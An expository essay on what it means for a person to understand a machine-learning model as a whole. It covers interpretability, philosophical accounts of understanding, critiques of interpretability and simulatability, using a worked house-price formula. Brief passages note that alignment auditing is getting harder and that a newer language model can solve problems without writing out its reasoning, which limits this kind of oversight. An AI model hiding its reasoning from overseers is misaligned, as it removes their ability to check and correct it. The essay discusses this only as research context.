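# What it means for a person to understand a machine learning model as a whole

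## What there is to understand in a trained model

Understanding a machine learning model as a whole means understanding how it behaves, or how it works, over every input it can take, which is more than knowing why it gave one particular output. Interpretability, the branch of computer science that studies this, has recently drawn in philosophers of science as well. According to *ML Interpretability* (Räz, 2022), a model is interpretable to the degree that people understand it. This leaves open what a person has to know or be able to do to understand a model, and researchers disagree about it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and wanted interpretability for reasons that sometimes conflicted. They disagree partly because there are several different things to understand in a trained model.

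### A model with three numbers

Imagine an estate agency that wants to estimate what a house will sell for from its floor area and its number of bathrooms. It has records of past sales. A programmer decides that the estimate will have this form:

price = b + w₁ × area + w₂ × bathrooms

The programmer does not choose b, w₁ and w₂. A fitting procedure does that, by searching for the values that bring the formula's estimates as close as possible to the recorded prices, for instance by making the sum of the squared differences as small as it can be. Say that the search ends here, with prices in euros and areas in square metres:

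price = 50,000 + 2,000 × area + 15,000 × bathrooms

For a house of 100 square metres with two bathrooms the formula gives 50,000 + 200,000 + 30,000, or 280,000 euros.

This is a trained model, a program that turns inputs into outputs using numerical settings, called parameters, that a procedure has fitted to data. This model has three parameters. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, contrast such programs with older, rule-based ones, whose creators fully determine the predictions, while the creators of a learning program specify only how it should arrive at its predictions.

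The house formula is a linear model, and Räz lists what makes such models easy to understand. Each coefficient has a plain meaning, here euros per square metre and euros per bathroom. The contributions are added together. An extra square metre adds 2,000 euros to the price of any house, so the formula has the same slope everywhere and its graph is a tilted plane. A person can also work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, a property Lipton calls simulatability.

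### Neural networks and language models

A neural network consists of many small units, called "neurons", arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, as the house formula does. Unlike the house formula, it then applies a nonlinear function to the sum, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The units in the next layer take these results as their inputs, and so on to the output. Networks with many layers are called "deep".

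Adding one such unit to the house formula is enough to show what the bend does:

price = 50,000 + 2,000 × area + 15,000 × bathrooms − 500 × max(0, area − 120)

Up to 120 square metres, the new term is zero and every estimate stays the same. Beyond that, each further square metre adds only 1,500 euros. The estimate for a house of 150 square metres with two bathrooms is now 365,000 euros, down from 380,000 under the old formula. One bend is easy to keep track of, but a large network has an enormous number of them, and later bends act on the results of earlier ones, so the effect of changing one input can depend on the values of all the others. Hardly any parameter in such a network has a meaning as plain as "euros per square metre".

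Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, but the trained network has millions of weights. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are far larger. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the interpretability researcher Cammarata discusses models with up to trillions of parameters.

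A language model also differs from the house formula in its input and output. Instead of two inputs with familiar names, it takes a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens, far too many to test them all. The model's output is a probability for every token that might come next. To produce a passage, the surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Most current language models are transformers, networks in which the calculations at each position in the text can draw on the positions before it.

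### Five objects of understanding

The *predictor function* is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs. In this example, it assigns a price to every combination of area and number of bathrooms. A formula, a tilted plane or an endless price list can all express the same function.

The *calculations* are the steps by which the program gets from input to output, and the same function can come from different steps. The agency could just as well compute

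price = 5,000 × (10 + 0.4 × area + 3 × bathrooms)

and quote the same price for every house. Someone who knew the predictor function perfectly could not tell from it which of the two programs the agency was running.

The two programs also have different *parameters*. One has 50,000, 2,000 and 15,000, and the other has 5,000, 10, 0.4 and 3. A reader needs to know the form of the calculation to interpret these numbers. For a linear model, the form and the parameters are enough to understand the function, since the parameters translate directly into its behaviour. Räz notes that in deep networks the relation between parameters and behaviour is not straightforward.

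A person can also understand the *training procedure*, which consists of the data, the form the programmer chose for the model, the measure of error and the method of search. One can understand it very well without knowing what model it produced. Lipton observes that for linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet. Such a proof doesn't show how much a bathroom adds to the price of a house in this particular town. Conversely, someone who has the finished formula can know all about its behaviour without knowing how many sales were used to train it.

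The last thing to understand is the *relation between the model and the world*. The formula alone can't show why the coefficient is 15,000. It might reflect what buyers will pay for a second bathroom, or it might reflect that houses with several bathrooms tend to be on expensive streets. In the second case, an owner who adds a bathroom expecting to raise the price by that much will be disappointed.

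Räz makes most of these distinctions himself and then concentrates on the predictor function. He argues that nobody understands a model without knowing what it does, but he grants that knowing this falls short of full understanding and that the border between the function and the inner workings is not always sharp. The philosopher Carlos Zednik, whose framework Beisbart and Räz review, connects these objects of understanding to the people who ask about them. Someone who builds a model will mostly ask how it turns inputs into outputs, while someone affected by one of its decisions is more likely to ask why it produced that decision.

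### One output or all of them

A local explanation covers a single output, or the model's behaviour near a single input. For a house priced at 280,000 euros, it might attribute 50,000 to the base price, 200,000 to the floor area and 30,000 to the bathrooms. Global understanding covers the model's behaviour across all inputs. In the linear house model the two are nearly the same, because the slope is the same near every house.

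The single bend is enough to make them differ. A person who studied the bent formula only on small houses would conclude that a square metre is worth 2,000 euros, which is correct for those houses, but would then overestimate the output for the 150-square-metre house by 15,000 euros. The local explanations were all true, but they came from only one side of the bend.

Many of the tools that researchers apply to neural networks are local in this way. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that counted most towards its classification. An account is local because it covers few inputs, whether it describes the function or the calculations. One method listed on Anthropic's interpretability research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, traces the computation step by step as a model responds to one prompt, which gives a local account of the inner workings. To get from any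 number of such accounts to the whole model, a person needs some reason to think that the unexamined inputs resemble the examined ones. There are 10⁵⁰ short texts to cover, so any conclusion about the whole model depends almost entirely on that reason.

### Understanding a model and understanding with it

People often want a model so they can learn about something else, such as tumours, house prices or the climate. Räz calls this understanding *with* a model and distinguishes it from understanding *of* the model.

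A person can know exactly what a model computes and still need facts about the world to see the danger in using it. Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues, who described a model trained to predict the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die. The model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the records, in which asthmatic patients died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that kept their death rate low.

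Philosophers disagree about whether people can learn about the world from a model they do not understand. Emily Sullivan argues that they can. In her view, the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence about how the model relates to its subject. Where that uncertainty is low, an opaque network trained to identify melanoma can improve scientists' understanding of melanoma. She compares the network to a program that computes factorials, whose users lose nothing by not knowing how the programmer implemented it. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, among others, hold that scientific understanding has to rest on means that are themselves intelligible, and Räz and Beisbart have challenged Sullivan's claim directly. The factorial comparison has a weakness, because users of that program know beforehand which function it computes, whereas people who train a melanoma network know its outputs on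 the images they have tried but have no independent definition of the function to check it against.

### Full access without understanding

Engineers at the company that trained a neural network can print every parameter, repeat any run, record every intermediate value, or delete a unit and see what changes. Most other things that people call black boxes cannot be inspected this fully. A bank's customer cannot see the bank's formula, and a neurologist cannot record every cell of a living brain.

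Lillicrap and Kording started from the observation that they had the full set of weights and elementary operations and could inspect any part of a trained network, yet neither they nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how the processing worked. Beyond pointing at the weights, they could not say how a network tells a cat from a dog or chooses a move in Go. The makers of language models have said much the same about their own products. Anthropic writes of language models on the front page of its research site that "nobody really knows how they work internally". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that every leading laboratory now has a team trying to find out what its own AI is doing.

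Of the five objects, the engineers lack a description that lies between the single multiplication and the finished answer. They have the parameters, and they understand each elementary operation, which is school arithmetic or close to it. They also understand the training code, which they wrote and which lecturers teach to students, but nobody wrote the model it produces. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told VandeHei and Allen that developers grow a model more than they design its specific behaviours. Beisbart and Räz trace the difficulty to the number of interacting neurons, which keeps scientists from easily matching the activity of neurons to features that people recognise in the data. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that success would mean having a language in which an engineer could write a capable network directly, without training it. They doubt that such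 a language exists for the harder tasks, because what a network learns from a complicated world may not compress into anything short.

They wrote that in 2019, and some researchers are now less pessimistic. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now holds that researchers can understand most individual neurons, even in the largest models he discusses. He offers this as a working hypothesis, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Even if Cammarata is right, researchers still have to explain what the neurons do together.

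Two of the teams best placed to attempt a complete account of a trained model have turned to other work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and others, December 2025) describes a move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that the team can tackle directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar move at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks and now favours research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The complete account is still outstanding, but a change of priorities does not prove it unreachable, and Lindsey's reasons include a pressing need for interpretability in present-day safety work.

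### Who needs to understand, and what

An average accuracy score shows how often a model errs but not on which cases, and a user needs to know both to decide how far to rely on it. In Lipton's example, handing decisions over to a model is not expected to make them worse if it errs only on cases that people also get wrong, but someone should keep watching it if it errs on cases that people find easy.

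Auditors also find scores insufficient. For example, courts have used programs that predict whether an offender will commit another crime, but high accuracy gives little assurance that the predictions do not discriminate by race. Auditors of language models have more concerns, and these are less clearly defined. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing for alignment (how well a model keeps to its intended goals) "is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques.

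The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 includes a right for people assessed by a model "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Beisbart and Räz think this is mainly a demand for justification, since a refused applicant wants the reasons for the decision and can have them without a full account of how the model works. Lipton adds that the reasons must be definite enough to contest. Applicants' global understanding of a model can also work against the lender. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, chose a simple type of model partly for its interpretability, and borrowers who know which factors count can raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits, without becoming more able to repay.

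Developers need to be able to examine a model's calculations. Lindsey wants interpretability to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to find its causes afterwards. Reading a model's written reasoning used to be a partial substitute, but he reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning out.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan has questioned whether any of these people need interpretability as such. She argues that they can define and pursue their goals of fairness, safety and justified reliance without referring to it. On her view, a bank worried about discrimination could simply measure it. Beisbart and Räz reply that understanding may be valuable in itself, and may also be useful for many different goals, as money is. Their reply is strongest when nobody can say beforehand what to measure, such as when a developer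 is looking for a kind of misbehaviour that no one has yet seen.

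## Philosophical accounts of understanding a thing as a whole

Few philosophers asked what understanding is until about 25 years ago. Before then, epistemologists, who study knowledge, had mostly asked what it takes to know a single fact. In *The Value of Understanding*, Grimm (2011) notes that the Greek word *episteme* may have meant something closer to understanding, roughly the ability to "see" how the parts of the world are systematically related.

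Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding* (2024), illustrates the difference between knowledge and understanding with her own hair. She can know that it is blond just by looking, without knowing anything about heredity, but to understand why it is blond she has to connect that fact with others.

### Objectual and explanatory understanding

*Objectual understanding* means understanding a subject matter, such as the climate or a trained model, by grasping how its elements are connected. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), takes this definition from Jonathan Kvanvig, who allows several kinds of connection. Two features may tend to occur together, one piece of information may support another, one statement may follow logically from another, or one thing may explain another. Someone who understands ferromagnetism in this sense grasps how a metal's temperature, overall magnetism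 and underlying microphysics are connected.

*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) quotes two other definitions of understanding. Linda Zagzebski writes of "grasping relations of parts to other parts", and John Greco of "knowledge of a system of dependence relations". Greco's definition is narrower because it excludes mere correlations, which are not dependence relations. It also makes understanding a kind of knowledge, which Kvanvig denies.

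*Explanatory understanding* is understanding why something is so by grasping a correct explanation. Beisbart condenses the existing accounts into a few conditions. The person must have an explanation, which Beisbart treats as an argument whose conclusion states the fact to be explained and which contains nothing irrelevant. The explanation must be correct, at least in its central respects. The person must also accept it, be justified in accepting it, and be able to reason with it.

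Alison Hills, one of the philosophers on whom Beisbart draws, lists six abilities that a person must have to understand why something is so. The house formula with the bend can illustrate them. Its last term, − 500 × max(0, area − 120), lowers the estimate for large houses, and it gives 365,000 euros for a house of 150 square metres with two bathrooms. An estate agent who has the six abilities can follow a colleague's explanation of this figure and repeat it in her own words. She can also work out the figure from the explanation and the explanation from the figure, and she can do both for slightly different houses. If she is told that the house has 160 square metres, she arrives at 380,000 euros. If she is told that another house of 150 square metres came out at 380,000 euros, she works out that it has a third bathroom.

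Her objectual understanding of the model covers more than individual prices. It includes, for instance, understanding that a bathroom adds the same amount to the price whatever the area, and that each extra square metre beyond the bend adds a quarter less than before it.

It is less clear what the elements of a neural network are. They could be single weights, units, or groups of units that do a job together. For someone interested only in the predictor function, they could be regions of possible inputs. None of the definitions settles this, so two people can each partly understand the same network while grasping connections between quite different things.

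Explanatory understanding of a network raises a different difficulty, which is that people may have an explanation they can't reason with. Engineers can print every multiplication that leads from a photograph to the output "cat". In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) argue that such networks are explainable, because adding complexity to an explanation does not make the thing any less explainable. Prasetya replies that this is false for explanations that work by unifying many phenomena under one pattern. Beisbart's ban on irrelevant information also counts against the printout, since many of its digits could have been different without changing the output. But even if Erasmus and Brunet are right, the engineers would lack understanding because they couldn't reason with the explanation.

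Researchers occasionally work out what a network's internal values represent. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets, searched for a formula that matched certain variables inside it, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. They had already built Newton's second and third laws into the network, and Beisbart calls this case "explanation in, explanation out". He asks whether a network can help people understand the planets or the weather, and concludes that scientists who have merely trained a network and used it successfully do not know whether it contains an explanation of what it predicts. For the same reason, they cannot describe what the network is doing in terms of planets or clouds.

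### Does one kind reduce to the other?

Kareem Khalifa holds that any philosophically relevant idea about scientific understanding can be restated "without loss" as an idea about explanations and what it takes to know them. If so, objectual understanding is only a matter of knowing explanations, or coming close to knowing them. Höhl also argues that scientific understanding and scientific explanation cannot be separated.

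Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, holds that objectual and explanatory understanding don't reduce to each other, and that neither is a form of knowledge. The main support for this comes from connections that don't explain anything. Beisbart accepts that a person who grasps only logical or evidential connections has some objectual understanding. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) adds cases in which people learn causes without anybody explaining them. A person who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may come to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards without being able to put it into words. Khalifa's supporters can reply that this person has an explanation but lacks the words for it. Páez, who sides with Lipton, grants that such causal information can be put into words.

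Following Grimm, Páez treats understanding why as objectual understanding on a small scale. In his view, nobody understands a single fact without understanding part of the whole it belongs to. For example, a person needs some grasp of the atmosphere as a system to say what a large volcanic eruption would do to global temperatures.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as an "explanation", as the house example shows. The agency could run either of two programs that compute the straight-line formula by different steps. Someone who sees that the two must always give the same price has grasped a logical connection, but that connection doesn't explain any price. Khalifa could answer that it explains why the two programs give the same price. If every correct answer to every question counts as an explanation, the reduction succeeds but is no longer very informative.

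Suppose researchers sort a million photographs into groups that a neural network treats alike, without knowing why it does so. Baumberger's later account, in *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019), explicitly allows understanding through a purely classificatory theory, so these researchers could already understand the network to some degree. On Khalifa's view, they have at best material for understanding it. Baumberger's wider notion suits trained models better, because much of what people want to know about a predictor function is descriptive, such as where its output stays flat or which inputs it treats as equivalent.

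### What grasp adds to knowledge

Páez imagines a man who knows that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth because he has often heard it from serious media. The man has never thought about how this happens, and he has no idea what would follow if all human activity ceased. According to Páez, he knows why the Earth is warming but doesn't understand why, because he lacks grasp, the ability to reason with what he knows.

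Philosophers disagree about whether this means that understanding is not a kind of knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that it is still a kind of knowledge. Luck can undermine both, as when someone has good grounds for a belief that is true only by accident, and people can be wrong about whether they have either. But he accepts that grasping is a different mental act from agreeing to a statement. In *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (2014), he adds that people primarily understand causal relationships themselves, rather than statements about them.

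Whichever account is right, we need a way to tell whether a person has grasped something, and the feeling of understanding is a poor sign. Räz takes two better tests from the philosophy of science and applies them to trained models.

In 2005, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that a theory is intelligible to people who can anticipate its qualitative consequences without exact calculation. Someone who understands the bent house formula in this sense can say immediately that the estimate never falls when the area grows, that an extension adds less to the estimate for a villa than for a cottage, and that a second bathroom adds the same amount to both. Räz mentions visualisation as one way of anticipating consequences, and a graph of this formula shows a slope that becomes less steep at 120 square metres.

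Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski instead ask whether a person can reason about a representation, manipulate it and use it to infer what would happen if things were different. Daniel Wilkenfeld goes further and defines understanding as representation manipulability, by which he means that the person can adjust a mental representation to draw new and useful conclusions. With the house formula, one can change either the house, as the estate agent did when she went from 150 to 160 square metres, or the model. If the programmer replaced 500 by 2,500, the estimate would fall by 500 euros for every square metre beyond 120, and estimates for small houses would stay the same. A trainee who has only memorised the sentence "the model marks down large houses" couldn't work that out.

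People can pass one test and fail the other. A clerk with pencil and paper can answer any question about a changed house without being able to tell, before calculating, whether the answer will go up or down. An experienced seller may have a good picture of the curve but get every figure slightly wrong.

For neural networks, the second test must be restricted to outputs that the person infers herself. An engineer who runs the network again on a different photograph finds out what the output would have been, but she hasn't inferred it. Páez argues that people who adjust the inputs and watch the outputs are not engaged in real counterfactual reasoning, which has to start from knowledge of how the model works. In his view, they only form generalisations on a very weak basis. The house formula supports him, since someone who tries only small houses will miss the bend. But the basis is weak because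 the person doesn't know the model's form. If she knew that the formula was a straight-line one with two inputs, she could work out all its parameters from three well-chosen houses and then infer the rest securely. No comparably simple form is available for a large network.

The qualitative test is also harder to apply than it looks. Most people can foresee some things about a language model, such as that it will usually reply in the language of the question. They can do this because they have used such systems, whereas de Regt and Dieks had in mind people who foresee the consequences of a theory they hold. Familiarity may still count as a third kind of understanding. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) defends *pragmatic understanding*, which a person has when they have skills that help them achieve certain aims with something and are responsible for having those skills.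 The second condition excludes ordinary sight, which most people did nothing to acquire and deserve no praise for. A radiologist who finds a tumour in an x-ray meets it, because she has trained for the task and controls how she looks.

Khalifa had set this practical kind of understanding aside as "clearly not explanatory", giving the example of someone who understands how to play the guitar. John Bengson takes it seriously but identifies it with an intellectual grasp of a method. Stuart objects that skill often comes before any such grasp, citing Poliseli's four-year study of ecologists, who often developed their skills before anyone had spelled out the methods. By Stuart's standard, a translator achieves a kind of understanding when she learns, over months, which passages a language model tends to get wrong and how to word requests to avoid those errors. But such skills are specific to a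 task, so hers would help her little in predicting how the same model would behave as a tutor or when handling a company's payments.

An account of understanding based on skills or abilities has a practical advantage because researchers can test whether people have them. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, recommend that their field conceive of understanding in terms of certain human abilities.

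### Does understanding have to be true?

Knowledge is factive, which means that nobody can know something false. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is factive too. Duncan Pritchard describes a man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. The man doesn't understand why his house burned down. Páez answers with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is, strictly speaking, false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

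Catherine Elgin denies that understanding has to be true. She calls the models and idealisations of science "felicitous falsehoods" and regards them as an essential part of what scientists understand. A representation has to be "true enough", meaning that it departs from the truth only where this doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. An underground map, for example, gets the distances between stations wrong but must get the lines and stations right. Moderate factivists hold that only the central statements have to be true. Insa Lawler, who defends factivity, replies to Elgin that falsehoods can help people understand something without becoming part of what they understand.

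The rule "every square metre adds 2,000 euros" is false of the bent formula, but it is true enough for an agency that sells only flats of up to 120 square metres, and it never leads the agency into error. Kvanvig has pointed out that people who use a false model and know where it goes wrong need not hold any false beliefs. He seems to be right in this example, since a seller who knows that the rule holds only up to 120 square metres believes nothing false. Little of the dispute remains once people know the limits of a simplification. With a neural network, though, they usually don't know where those limits are.

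Beisbart and Räz describe the result as a dilemma. People can understand many networks only with the help of simplifications, and these are false. Cynthia Rudin has argued that a completely accurate explanation would duplicate the complicated original. Explanations of networks would then be either false or too complicated to use. Beisbart and Räz suggest requiring explanations to be true but allowing some understanding without a true explanation. People could then have a moderate understanding through simplified models while they wait for a true explanation of how these networks work. This solution doesn't work for anyone who, like Khalifa, equates understanding with knowing an explanation or getting close to it.

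Páez goes further and says that for opaque models it is impossible *in principle* to reach the true causal explanation. His reasons don't fully support this claim. He cites the randomness in data selection and training, but a finished network ordinarily repeats the same calculation for the same input, and its makers can record every step. He also notes that a network may have millions of interdependent values. That is a good reason to doubt that anybody can grasp the true explanation, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. Trained models are an unusually favourable case for falsehoods of Elgin's sort, because researchers can check a simplification against the model itself on as many inputs as their computing resources allow.

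### Degrees of understanding

*Explicating Objectual Understanding* distinguishes outright claims that someone understands a thing from graded claims that she understands it better than someone else does, and Baumberger's account there covers both. On this account, to understand a subject by means of a theory, a person must be sufficiently committed to the theory. How well she understands the subject then depends on how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how well justified her commitment is. The context determines how much is enough to say outright that she understands the subject.

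A person can do well on one of these dimensions and badly on another. A seller who uses the 2,000-euro rule fluently has an excellent grasp of a theory that fits the bent formula only up to 120 square metres. A trainee who carries the exact formula on a card but can't work with it has a perfect theory and hardly any grasp of it. Neither understands the model better in every respect, so ranking them requires deciding how much each dimension matters. The conflict is much greater for a network, because the full list of weights is completely accurate but nobody can use it, and any description that people can use leaves out most of the network.

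A model's size also affects how well people can understand it, even if its form stays simple. Räz thinks that understanding generally declines as the number of inputs grows. In a linear model with two thousand inputs, each coefficient still has a plain meaning and a person can look up any one of them, but she may no longer see how they work together. Räz leaves open whether, beyond some point, people cannot grasp the model at all.

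### Interpretability as a kind of understanding

Páez wants researchers in explainable AI to seek objectual understanding of opaque models instead of explanations. In his view, they now call anything that makes a model clearer an explanation, so the word has lost any definite meaning, and explanations in the stricter philosophical sense are out of reach. He holds that understanding why is objectual understanding on a small scale, and concludes that people who want to understand a single decision also need some objectual understanding of the model.

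He thinks the best way to understand an opaque model as a whole is through simpler models that imitate it, such as decision trees. These have to match the original well enough, come with enough information about where they fail, and make sense to their intended users. A doctor or a parole officer therefore needs a different simple model from the one a programmer needs. He is sceptical of what he calls functional understanding, which means attending to a model's purpose and to how its outputs vary with its inputs. He argues that settling for this amounts to trusting the model like an oracle. A good record on past data doesn't show that the model has picked up patterns that will last, and it doesn't help assign responsibility when the model makes a harmful decision.

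Páez's position contains a tension. When researchers fit a decision tree to a network's outputs, a person can grasp the tree's branches, but these need not correspond to anything inside the network. The tree and the network are connected only by giving similar outputs for similar inputs, which Páez himself considers insufficient. His argument is stronger against conclusions drawn from a few trials than against a well-tested grasp of the whole predictor function.

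Beisbart and Räz also think that interpretability is about objectual understanding, but for a different reason. People ask many sorts of questions about a model, not just requests for explanation, and objectual understanding covers the answers to all of them. It also helps with the worry that interpretability is merely subjective. A loan applicant and an engineer care about different aspects of a model, so one may be satisfied when the other isn't, but whether someone has dealt with a particular aspect properly is an objective matter.

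### Krishnan's argument against interpretability

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) challenges the assumption that there is an important black box problem. She argues that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Defining an interpretable model as one that people can understand doesn't help much while it is unclear what understanding amounts to here, and whether people are supposed to understand the output, the inner workings or the justification. She infers that nobody can tell whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, correctly defines interpretability, because there is no precise meaning to compare it with.

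Räz replies by starting with models that practitioners already agree are interpretable, such as linear models and small decision trees, and asking what people grasp about each. The answers differ between classes of models, but each is reasonably clear. No single definition emerges, so Räz concedes part of Krishnan's premise. This matters less, however, because people can drop the general word and say which kind of understanding they mean, and of what. In *Against Interpretability*, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Krishnan's article, Pedeferri (2021) says that Krishnan herself does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

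She next argues that causes are not reasons. People who explain an answer by describing how their neurons fired haven't justified it, and describing the causal path through a neural network doesn't justify its output either. In the house formula, the cause of a lower estimate is that the last term came to 15,000 euros. A reason might be that large houses in this town sell for less per square metre. This is an argument against offering a model's inner workings to someone who wants to know whether its decision was right, though a developer looking for a fault does want the cause.

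Krishnan also claims that people can reach the goals of interpretability by other means. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman 2023) considers these goals one at a time, including justified belief in a model's outputs. Here Krishnan refers to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A good track record would then be enough. Buijsman objects that a track record covers the outputs in general, while people also want to know whether to trust a particular one. Software can flag an unusual input, but the flag doesn't show whether the model handles that input sensibly. If an estate agency had never sold a house of 400 square metres, for example, a warning would only give the agent reason to be careful. If she knew the model's formula, she could see that it still uses 1,500 euros per square metre at that size and judge whether that is plausible.

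Another goal is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan recommends measuring it, running the model on artificial data, and examining the training data. Buijsman largely agrees, but adds that these methods are not guaranteed to find every problem and that explanations may still help. Krishnan allows that they may, and calls interpretability "one tool among many".

The last of these purposes is to combine a model's output with other evidence, especially when the output conflicts with a human expert's judgment. Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which features the model and the expert each rely on. If they reach the same conclusion from different features, the agreement should make people more confident. If they rely on the same features, the agreement supports the expert's way of handling the data but is not fully independent evidence. Buijsman finds this insufficient when both use the same features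 and reach opposite conclusions. Two people who disagree in this way ask each other for reasons. Agreement can also mislead if the expert and the model share a bias.

Krishnan proposes finding out which features a classifier relies on by testing it and examining its training data, without following its internal steps. Someone who learns in this way what the outputs depend on knows dependence relations, and by Greco's definition that is already some objectual understanding of the model. Krishnan's argument is therefore mainly an objection to requiring people to see a model's internal steps, and a much weaker objection to requiring them to understand it.

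She concludes that a focus on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space", because it treats one possible solution as the problem. Others have followed the advice to start from the ends. *EIS II*, an essay on interpretability for AI safety, quotes her and adds that engineers should judge different classes of solutions by the same standard. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), considers opacity a problem in medicine insofar as it may prevent a model from working on new patients or prevent doctors and machines from making good decisions together.

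Krishnan accepts that interpretability might still be needed for two purposes, scientific discovery and public acceptance. Buijsman adds contesting decisions, accountability and correcting faulty models. He admits that his replies don't amount to a positive argument for requiring explanations, and he suspects that the matter depends partly on an empirical question, whether people who understand why a model gave an output are better at spotting its mistakes.

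## Simulatability: working through the whole model by hand

Krishnan's complaint that "interpretability" has no precise meaning applies least to simulatability, which Lipton had defined four years earlier. Lipton calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". More practically, he says that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction".

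Contemplating a model requires holding all of it in mind at once, while stepping through it requires attention to only one line at a time, as in long division. Lipton connects the two abilities by remarking that an interpretable model is a simple one, and they do go together for very simple models. Anyone who can keep the house formula in mind can also use it to work out a price. With larger models, a person may have one ability without the other.

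Lipton presents stepping through a model as necessary for full understanding, but doesn't claim that it is sufficient. The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* attributes a complete definition to him, in which a neural network is interpretable "if and only if" a person could step through its procedure and reach the same decision in a reasonable amount of time.

### The size of a model and the length of one calculation

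A decision tree is a model made of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the floor area above 120 square metres?" Each answer leads to another question or to an output. Lipton notes that the number of questions in a tree can grow much faster than the number on any one path to an output. He suggests that simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction.

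In a balanced tree of depth 20, every path has 20 questions. The number of questions doubles at each level, so the whole tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575 questions. At one question a second, a person can reach any output in 20 seconds but would need about twelve days of continuous reading to get through the whole tree once. Each additional level adds one second to the calculation and roughly doubles the reading time.

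Some programs are quick to learn but slow to work through by hand. Monte Carlo tree search, a method for playing board games, tries out many continuations from the current position and favours the moves that turn out well. According to the forum post, someone could learn the method in an hour, but working through an entire example on paper "may take ages".

A large neural network is out of reach in both respects. Each weight is normally used in one multiplication and one addition for every token, or word fragment, so a network with a billion weights needs about two billion steps to produce one token. At one step a second, that takes about 63 years, and a reply of 100 tokens takes more than 6,000. Some recent language models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so they need far fewer steps than their size suggests, but they still need billions.

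The table counts every arithmetic operation or comparison as one step.

| Model | Size | Steps for one output | Time at one step a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| House formula with the bend | 5 parameters | 8 | 8 seconds |
| Neural network with two inputs and three hidden units | 13 parameters | 21 | 21 seconds |
| Balanced decision tree of depth 20 | 1,048,575 questions | 20 | 20 seconds |
| Linear model with 10,000 inputs | 10,001 parameters | 20,000 | 5½ hours |
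| Neural network with a billion weights | 1,000,000,000 weights | about 2,000,000,000 | 63 years |

### Are linear models and trees interpretable by nature?

Lipton argues that a model isn't interpretable just because it is a linear model, rule list or decision tree, though many researchers treat these families as interpretable and neural networks as opaque. His reasoning is that a person can work through only so much in a reasonable time, however that time is defined. Linear models, rule lists and trees can grow past any such limit, while some neural networks stay well below it. In the table, the small neural network takes 21 seconds to work through and the wide linear model takes most of a working day.

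The model families also overlap. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) calls it a "cheeky fact" that a very simple one-layer neural network is equivalent to ordinary linear regression. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) count a network with a single unit as simulatable but exclude systems with too many rules. They also describe how a tree stops being simulatable as it grows. A person can work through a small tree unaided, but has to take a larger one apart to study the pieces, and can analyse a very large tree with complicated questions only by using mathematics.

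Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different test. He takes a model that everyone considers transparent, adds one property of deep networks, and asks whether experts could still say, on inspection, why it generally gives the outputs it does. He thinks they could not when the added property is size. He anticipates the objection that a Naive Bayes classifier weighs each piece of evidence separately, so a reader could go through its parameters one by one. He replies that if a 50-word film review has four positive words and two negative ones, a person can say that the four outweigh the two, but as reviews get longer, the number of words that matter eventually exceeds what anyone can hold in short-term memory.

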